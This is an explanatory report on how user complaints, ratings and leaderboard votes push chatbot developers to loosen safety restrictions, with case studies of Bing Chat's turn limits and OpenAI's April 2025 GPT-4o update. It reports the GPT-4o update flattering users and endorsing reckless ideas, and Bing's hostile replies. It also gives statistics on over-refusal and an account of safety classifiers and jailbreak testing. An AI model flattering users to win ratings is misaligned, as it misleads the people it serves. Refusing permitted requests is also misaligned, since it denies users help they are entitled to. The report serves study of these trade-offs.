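# User pressure and the loosening of safety restrictions on deployed chatbots

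## How a chatbot is restricted, and what counts as loosening it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language. Their developers also set limits, which may block discussion of certain subjects, keep some functions from users under 18, or end a conversation after a fixed number of messages. In this report, a restriction is any such limit on what a deployed chatbot will do, for whom, or for how long.

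Developers often add a restriction after a chatbot has misbehaved, and users often complain until the developer relaxes it. User pressure consists of complaints, poor ratings, cancelled subscriptions and lobbying by people who use the chatbot. Outside pressure comes from people acting in some other role, such as regulators, courts, journalists, parents, investors and campaigners. It is unclear whether all this pressure mainly pushes developers to loosen restrictions, and whether it affects the safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. The answer depends partly on how the restrictions are implemented, since developers can change some in an evening but must retrain a model to change others, and users notice some changes at once but never learn of others.

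### Where a developer can set a limit

The simplest restriction is a cap on use, such as a maximum number of messages per conversation or per week. Microsoft set caps on Bing Chat conversations in February 2023. A cap is only a setting on the company's servers, so engineers can change it almost at once. Users notice a cap when they reach it, but they may not know the reason for it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic let most subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on its model Claude Fable 5 during the first week of July 2026. A cap like that can ration computing power as easily as it can prevent harm.

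Written instructions take little more effort. Before each conversation, the developer inserts a system prompt, a text that gives the model current information and directs its behaviour. Small edits to this prompt can have large effects. Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt when its chatbot Grok began to copy the tone of extremist posts on the social network X. It took Grok offline, removed the offending lines and rewrote the prompt, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

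Users can sometimes read part of these instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish, and the updates do not apply to the API, which outside software uses to call the model. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a dated archive of the published prompts. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and found new instructions to refuse song lyrics and drawings of known characters. He suspected, from the timing alone, that the lyrics rule was related to a lawsuit by music publishers. An automated summary on his site also lists deletions, including a rule, meant to discourage dependence, against inviting users to keep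 talking, so one revision can tighten some restrictions and loosen others.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from raw text, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the better-rated kind more likely. If the signals favour declining a dangerous request, the model learns to decline. The same method can also train a model to refuse less. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rated answers to harmless prompts by averaging two scores, one for helpfulness and one, from the model GPT-5-mini, for not refusing. It also set out a five-step scale of refusal: a direct answer; a hedged or partial answer; a plain refusal; a refusal that cites policy; and a response that turns down even safe neighbouring requests,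 scolds the user or ends the conversation. A developer can therefore loosen a chatbot by degrees, and anyone who counts refusals as yes or no will miss some of the change.

Editing a chatbot's system prompt is faster than retraining its model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on the Sunday night to reduce the effect. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. New training is slower, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the April update proactively and that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

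A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that scores requests or answers for danger. The developer blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Moving the threshold only requires changing a number, but retraining the classifier takes weeks. Anthropic needed about two weeks for a new cybersecurity classifier in June 2026. The developer also decides whether to tell users when a classifier acts. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also been limiting the model's help with AI development without telling them. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made those safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined them.

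A developer can block a request without refusing it by routing it to another model. When that model is less capable, the handover is a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback in which requests that look like hacking may go to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI accepts that its detectors can mistake legitimate security work for misuse. In September 2025, the company began testing a different kind of switch, for conversations on sensitive and emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that users who do not ask may never notice the switch.

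Four months after OpenAI launched its model router alongside GPT-5, it quietly removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. An unnamed source said that slow answers from the stronger models had reduced the number of daily users, and OpenAI cited user feedback. The router had also been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them, and that stopped too. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. Even if it did, a general benchmark score doesn't show how the model handles those particular messages, which is what determines whether OpenAI loosened a restriction.

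Age checks restrict some users and not others. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates, from behaviour and account details, whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. A user's restrictions can change even when the rules don't. An updated prediction can move an account from the adult version to the teen version, as OpenAI explains in *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult whose account is moved this way can verify their age through an outside company, Persona. The change is fairly easy to check because the account settings show whether the teen safeguards apply, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*.

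Finally, a developer can withdraw a feature or a whole model. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody that day, a change that was obvious to anyone who used them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

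### Over-refusal and the two kinds of error

Much of the complaint about restrictions concerns over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request that is harmless under the developer's own rules. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024), a test set for over-refusal, counts a refusal as excessive when the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. Its examples include a silly question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a borderline one from a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) identifies one main cause by citing XSTest, an earlier test whose 250 handwritten prompts showed that models react to alarming words rather than to the request around them. Explaining the reason for a request does not always help, since the same paper found that models refused more often when prompts invoked legal authority. It also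 cites cybersecurity research in which models refused more often after users said they had authorisation.

The phrase "under the developer's own rules" separates mistaken refusals from intended ones. A Claude user who is refused the chorus of a recent song may be just as annoyed as the shopkeeper, but Anthropic's rules call for that refusal. Users complain about mistakes and rules in much the same language, though a developer who wants to satisfy them has to respond differently to each.

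A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a dangerous one through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines both terms slightly differently, by whether content falls within the scope the company has chosen to guard. Under that definition, blocking an honest virologist's question may not be a false positive, because Anthropic guards virology on purpose.

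Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably benign requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that they are more likely to catch the harmful requests just beyond it. Narrowing the margin blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more dangerous ones.

### Moved thresholds and better classifiers

A change loosens a chatbot's restrictions if the chatbot then answers more of the same requests from the same users, and tightens them if it answers fewer. A developer who uses a classifier to block dangerous requests can loosen restrictions in two ways that look alike to a user. The developer can move the classifier's threshold, which blocks fewer harmless requests but also lets more dangerous ones through, or improve the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests and still catches as many dangerous ones.

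The difference is easy to overlook because developers may first decide how many refusals to tolerate, then accept whatever protection the classifier provides within that limit. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) without exceeding set limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than an unguarded system on long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds for some of their tests so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic. If complaints persuade a company to choose a lower limit, the same classifier will catch fewer jailbreaks.

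Suppose a biology filter handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and 20% of the harmless ones. The developer has two possible replacements, each of which blocks only 3% of the harmless requests. Filter A still blocks 95 of the dangerous requests, while Filter B blocks 80.

| | Old filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked, of 999,900 | 199,980 | 29,997 | 29,997 |
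| Dangerous requests blocked, of 100 | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| Dangerous requests let through | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total blocks | 200,075 | 30,092 | 30,077 |
| Fall in total blocks | | 85% | 85% |

Filter A uses a better classifier, while Filter B moves the threshold and lets through four times as many dangerous requests as before. Yet a company could announce an 85% reduction in blocked requests with either one. Dangerous requests are so rare that the 15 that A catches and B misses barely affect a total of some 30,000 blocks, and B's reduction is very slightly larger. Users would not notice the difference either, because both filters treat harmless requests the same way.

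Real updates can combine the two. A company may train a more accurate classifier and use part of the improvement to make the filter more lenient, so that it catches, say, 90. A developer who wants to quiet complaints this week can move a threshold, but a better classifier will take longer.

An outsider needs a figure for protection as well as one for refusals to tell the changes apart. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports both. Refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% under the first system to 0.05% under the new one, a drop of 87%. People hired or invited to attack the new system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any method Anthropic had tested. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals, and testers' attacks don't measure how many dangerous requests the system misses in ordinary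 use. Still, the figures show no obvious loss of protection. When Anthropic reported an 85% fall in fallbacks for Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, it gave no miss rate and said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

A developer can also loosen a chatbot by changing the rules without changing the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Elsewhere the same announcement describes the 60% as a fall in false positives. The two descriptions do not match, because blocking a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rules and became a mistake only when the rules changed. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions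 and leaves the restrictions unchanged for everyone else.

### Four questions for every case

1. Who pressed? It may have been users, or people in another role such as regulators or investors, and users can press by drifting away as well as by complaining.
2. In which direction did they press, toward a chatbot that answers more or one that answers less?
3. Had the developer added the restriction after misbehaviour? If so, relaxing it brings back the conditions in which the chatbot went wrong, unless the developer has fixed the cause in the meantime. A limit that a developer set as a precaution at launch, or to save computing power, has no such history.
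4. Did protection fall, or did only errors fall? Without some measure of the dangerous requests that got through before and after, nobody outside the company can say.

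## Bing Chat's conversation limits, February to June 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched the new Bing, a version of its search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI large language model. Users had to join a waiting list, and those who got in soon posted odd conversations online. Some replies were merely wrong. Fortune (2023) described a user who asked when the second *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool and was told that it was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. Other replies were hostile or emotional. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these conversations, includes one in which the chatbot boasted that it could get round people's security and privacy without their noticing. In another chat, a New York Times reporter asked about the chatbot's inner desires, and it declared its love for the reporter and called the reporter's marriage loveless.

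About a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its intended tone in chats of 15 or more questions. It said that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing sends the model the recent conversation with each new message. This helps explain both faults, since a quarrel becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next reply.

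Yet in its post on Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft thanked users for a few two-hour chat sessions and welcomed "social entertainment" as a popular use it had not fully foreseen.

### From 5 turns to 30

On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the 5-turn cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also promised to explore higher caps.

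The cap came with other restrictions. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing also stopped discussing itself, and Willison described aggressive filters that cut off a conversation when a user drew out the chatbot's opinions or feelings. Futurism linked to an Ars Technica story about fans unhappy with a "lobotomized" Bing. Those fans may have minded the filters as much as the cap.

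After four days, Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per conversation and 60 a day. "We have received feedback from many of you wanting a return of longer chats," it wrote in the announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*. Executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter, often in a single sentence.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Microsoft's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
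| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Very long chats can confuse the model |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | No new reason; Microsoft had promised this rise on 21 February |
| Early March | 8 | 100, then 120 | None; Microsoft published no announcement |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Engineers were making "steady progress" on quality |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | None |
| 25–26 March | 20 | 200 | A weekend test "to see how things go", which Microsoft then made permanent |
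| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None specific; the release notes mention product feedback in general |

On 24 February Microsoft raised the daily limit, but not the number of turns allowed per conversation, and stopped counting ordinary searches toward the daily limit. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said that a new system prompt, version 96, had to come before the number of turns per conversation could rise. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes him as saying that the prompt changed the chatbot's tone and "relaxes some constraints". About a week later users noticed that they had 8 turns, and Parakhin confirmed the change, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*.

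The limit then fell from 8 turns back to 6 by accident. Parakhin called the brief drop a "regression", meaning that an update had broken something that used to work. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reported that he mentioned it in the same message that revealed the new daily limit of 120. The drop should not be counted as a deliberate tightening, because nobody at Microsoft had decided to lower the limit.

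Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, announced the rise to 10 turns on 8 March, and Digital Trends quoted his remark about steady progress. He gave no reason for the next rise, to 15, in the message that Neowin (2023) reproduced. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* reports that Microsoft first tested the limit of 20 in an unannounced weekend trial, which Michael Schechter, another Microsoft vice president, confirmed to users who had noticed it. Microsoft soon listed the new limit as an ordinary update.

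The last increase, to 30 turns, came more than two months later. Microsoft also applied the new limit to old conversations, according to its *Bing Preview Release Notes*, so a user who had run out of turns could reopen a chat and continue. On 20 May, Parakhin had announced that a single message could contain 4,000 characters, up from 2,000 (OnMSFT, 2023). Thirty turns in June could therefore hold far more than six times as much text as the February allowance.

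### The cap after June

In the autumn of 2023, some users were still asking for more turns, wanting 40 or 50 for work such as research papers, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). Parakhin answered, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously." He said the cap now served mostly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

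Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in November 2023 and then lifted the limits for one group of users at a time. In January 2024 it dropped the daily limit for free users but still monitored for automated scraping, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April 2024 it removed both limits for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365. People with a work account but no licence still had 30 turns per conversation and 300 chats a day, according to an undated table in Microsoft's *Features in Copilot*.

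Microsoft planned to remove the limits on Copilot's website first and in its apps later, so the change did not reach every paying customer at once. On 10 May 2024, a business user complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot kept ending conversations, calling this "incredibly annoying" (Zhamatix (2024), in *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*).

By 2024, the length of a conversation depended partly on who was paying. Microsoft had made a similar distinction in May 2023, when it let people use Bing Chat without a Microsoft account but limited them to 5 turns. A model should drift just as easily whether or not the user has signed in, so that limit probably had more to do with sign-ups or bots than with hostile replies. The reason for the paying businesses' limit is less clear, because they also got priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

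Microsoft (2026) does not list a turn limit among the safeguards for the consumer version of Copilot, so Microsoft had probably removed the cap by then. It does list a notice that may suggest a break to someone who has been chatting continuously for a long time.

### Complaint, repair or plan

Microsoft may have raised the cap because users complained, because its engineers had made long chats safer, or because it was carrying out a staged release that would have gone ahead anyway.

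If complaints drove the rises, Microsoft should have acted soon after the outcry and made the biggest increase to the limit that users disliked most. The timing fits well, since the cap met a backlash on social media and Microsoft raised it within four days. But the sizes of the increases fit badly, because users had asked for longer conversations, and in the first week Microsoft doubled the daily limit but added only one turn to each conversation. The daily limit had the least to do with the hostile replies, since someone who has twenty short chats in a day never reaches the length at which those replies began.

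Microsoft's own references to feedback are weak evidence that user pressure loosened the limits. Endicott writes in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* that user feedback "convinced" the company to raise them, but the article relies on Microsoft's blog post. Microsoft had also described the original cap as a change "based on your feedback", so crediting users for both the tightening and the loosening may just be politeness. When users asked for 40 or 50 turns later in the year, Parakhin defended the limit of 30.

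If engineering fixes drove the increases instead, the gaps between them should be uneven, and each increase should follow an improvement to the chatbot. The rise to 8 turns fits this best, because Parakhin had said beforehand that the new prompt must come first. In release notes published in early March, Microsoft claimed to have improved behaviour that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". Mehdi's remark on 8 March also supports this explanation. But Microsoft had announced no such fix when it raised the limit to 6, and version 96 of the prompt itself loosened some restrictions.

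By late March the engineers' stated concern was speed. Parakhin wanted to "keep relaxing constraints in every mode", but first he had to deal with unexplained delays before the chatbot began to answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft To Relax Bing Chat Limits On Balanced Mode Before Other Modes* (2023). The same site interpreted the weekend trial of 20 turns as a test of how the servers handled the load. Part of the engineering work delaying a higher cap therefore concerned computing capacity, and improving that would have made long chats faster without making them safer.

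Bing Chat had no conversation limit at launch, according to *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023), whereas a planned rollout should start with a low limit and raise it on a schedule, whether or not anybody complains. Microsoft instead staged the number of people with access, through a waiting list. It said it was testing in the open to find unusual cases, such as very long chats, that internal testing would not typically turn up. However, Willison pointed to an earlier warning in a public support thread from November 2022, where a user reported similar misbehaviour during a quiet trial of the chatbot in India and possibly elsewhere.

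After 17 February the changes look more like a staged release. Microsoft promised to explore higher caps on the day it imposed the first one, announced the daily limit of 100 three days ahead, and tried out 20 turns over a weekend before keeping them. The daily limit was exactly ten times the conversation limit at 5, 6, 15, 20 and 30 turns, which suggests that Microsoft picked round figures rather than using tests to find the exact length at which chats went wrong. By 30 March Parakhin was saying that the ultimate goal was to remove the limits, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat To Ultimately Remove Chat Limits* (2023).

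Complaints probably explain why the first rise came so quickly and was so small, because one extra turn was an easy way to show that the company was listening. They explain much less of what followed, since Microsoft had praised long chats before it capped them and users were asking for something it already wanted. The pace of later changes seems to have depended on the new prompt and the servers. It is impossible to say how long the limit would have stayed at 5 if nobody had objected.

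### Whether the hostile replies came back

Microsoft had reported problems in chats of 15 or more questions, and users could not have chats that long again until the limit rose to 15 turns on 13 March, and later to 20 and 30. The earlier increases therefore could not have shown much about whether long chats still caused those problems.

In its April 2023 account of Bing's safeguards, which it updated after the turn limit had reached 20, Microsoft described the limit as its remedy for "conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other approaches. It did not claim to have fixed the problem by then. Microsoft (2024) repeated both statements almost word for word in February 2024, eight months after the limit rose to 30.

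The April document describes how Microsoft tested Bing for harmful content. One chatbot played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 then labelled any harmful content. Microsoft reran such tests whenever the product changed. The document does not give the results, so it cannot show whether a 20-turn chat was more likely to turn hostile than a 5-turn chat.

The risk may have stayed small because few people used the longest chats. If Parakhin was right that nobody reached 30 turns, the last increase in the limit exposed few people to anything new. His claim is hard to reconcile with the February figure of 1% of conversations at 50 or more messages, which would mean at least 25 turns if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately. Some of those long chats may have come from early testers who were trying to provoke the chatbot and later lost interest. Even so, 1% of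 the 100 million chats Microsoft had counted by the spring of 2023 would be a million conversations.

Microsoft changed the prompt, the filters and the available tones during the same weeks that it raised the turn limit, and any of these changes could have suppressed hostile replies. Calm conversations at 20 or 30 turns would therefore not have proved that the higher limit was harmless on its own.

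## How user complaints reach the people who set the restrictions

Bing Chat's users could complain to Microsoft's executives on Twitter, and sometimes an executive replied. Most dissatisfaction reaches a developer less directly, through a thumbs-down button, a vote on a leaderboard or a fall in the number of people who come back the next day. In a social media post, a user can explain what the chatbot refused and why the refusal was wrong, whereas a thumbs-down records only that somebody disliked an answer, and a user who leaves may give no reason.

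### Public backlash

A public outcry can work within days, because executives see it themselves and have a reputation to protect. In June 2026, users objected to hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, which Anthropic had mentioned in the model's system card, a document about its testing and safeguards. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that by 11 June the company had promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic said visible limits have to be sturdier, and so take longer to build, because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden limits could be narrower, with very few false positives, and had let it release the model sooner.

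Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see each time this happened. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison wanted it to drop the whole category. The visible version might block more harmless requests at first, so the outcry may have made Fable 5 slightly stricter for a while.

A developer can't tell from an outcry how many users share the complaint. The hidden limits applied to only a tiny share of traffic, but the people affected were AI researchers, who know how to draw attention to a complaint.

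### Ratings that feed into training

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's staff compare these ratings in A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets a new version of the model while everyone else keeps the old one. The company has also used the ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. A complaint can have an effect without anyone reading it, but only when the model is next updated.

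OpenAI collected a second kind of rating by showing users two answers and asking which they preferred. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT ran these comparisons millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these ratings scored little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. People liked the model anyway, so engineers kept using the ratings for later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

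A thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't show whether the request was harmless. If such ratings go into training without correction, a mistaken refusal counts the same as a correct one, and the model learns to refuse less in general.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of an update to GPT-4o, then had some users try the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return each day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

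The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them to win approval, and users sometimes rate such responses more highly.

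OpenAI did not give the weights it used, so this example of how it can happen uses invented numbers. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the two count equally, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer even though the primary signal still penalises flattery. This happens whenever thumbs ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total weight.

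OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company ran no test for sycophancy before launch. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model, and some reported that this one felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had favourable numbers from users and doubts from a few specialists when it launched the update, a decision it later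 described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the new tone. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when one person claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". Another user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already included an instruction not to flatter people.

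Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI had withdrawn the update by about Tuesday.

The A/B tests had probably measured a real preference. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside a plainer one but come to hate flattery when they get it all the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, gives a similar explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A comparison of two answers or a single thumbs-up cannot show whether people will tire of flattery.

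The withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was one of the updates Altman had just called sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI responded to the backlash by removing the most flattering version within days, but GG, which was milder, remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for those who missed it.

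The episode shows that ratings can weaken a safeguard by accident, since no user had asked for a chatbot that endorsed reckless decisions and nobody at OpenAI had decided to provide one. It also shows that users sometimes complain that a chatbot is too compliant, and that a developer will respond. But flattery makes an answer worse for the person who receives it, and anyone can recognize it in a screenshot. A user who gets a competent answer to a dangerous question has no similar reason to object, so the April complaints are poor evidence that users would notice and resist other kinds of loosening.

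OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, doubted that anyone could fully solve sycophancy yet. He told Fortune that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery "when it’ll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025).

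### Votes on public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, users compare two models' answers to their prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers follow closely. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told staff in a late 2025 memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" and called for "better use of user signals". About seven months earlier, user signals had helped to make GPT-4o worse. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, drawing on the same newspaper, reports that Altman also wanted ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions, which could equally mean greater ability or fewer refusals.

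Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used Arena votes to measure how much a refusal lowers a model's chance of winning a vote. He started with 57,477 pairs of answers and kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one prompt, so that earlier messages could not affect the vote. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on answers held back for testing.

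The categories separate ethical refusals, where the model declines because of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability to answer. A disclaimer is an answer with a warning about either kind of limit.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
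| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for which models were competing, the length of both answers and how closely each matched the prompt. In that regression, ethical refusals lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and technical refusals by 21.

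One explanation is that an ethical refusal implies a judgement about the person who asked, whereas a technical refusal only indicates a limitation of the model. The votes can't confirm this, because voters don't give reasons and the two kinds of refusal occur in response to different questions. For example, when a model declines to give today's gold price because it has no live data, some voters will know that a price from a rival model may be made up.

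Ethical refusals are also the most common kind of safety refusal. Among the refusals that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited a policy. Pasch's ethical category may cover more than that 70%, since he counted a bare "I cannot help with that request" as ethical when the user had asked how to hack a computer.

Voters were a little more forgiving when a refusal had a clear justification. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as possibly harmful. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes, compared with 7% for other refusals, but they still lost about four times as often as they won. A developer who trained a model to climb this ranking would have a reason to make it answer flagged requests too.

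In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked about 480 people to judge chatbots' responses to sensitive requests. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the intent behind the request accounted for 0.04%. People reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. Partial answers are therefore an attractive compromise for developers, but using them in place of full refusals of dangerous requests would also loosen safety restrictions.

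Users may prefer a wrong answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each saw 18 exchanges containing correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the false ones, then the refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, so the results apply to safety refusals only by analogy. They do show that satisfaction scores can rise when a chatbot gives false answers instead of refusing.

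Developers often ask one model to grade another's answers, which is cheaper than asking people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that these AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. A company that tests with AI judges may therefore be surprised by how much users dislike its chatbot's refusals.

### Users who leave

Some dissatisfied users stop using the chatbot or cancel their subscription, and product managers see this in usage figures. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company and began to track usage hourly, daily, weekly and monthly. By April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting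 with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Low app store ratings are a public version of the same signal. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reported that the Gemini app's average rating on Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after users noticed stricter filters in August 2026.

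Usage figures don't show why people left, and a company can't easily run an experiment to find out, because testing a looser refusal policy on live users would mean deliberately answering risky requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing conversation logs instead. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it will sometimes refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer. Because mostly chance decided which users were refused, a difference in their behaviour should be an effect of the refusal.

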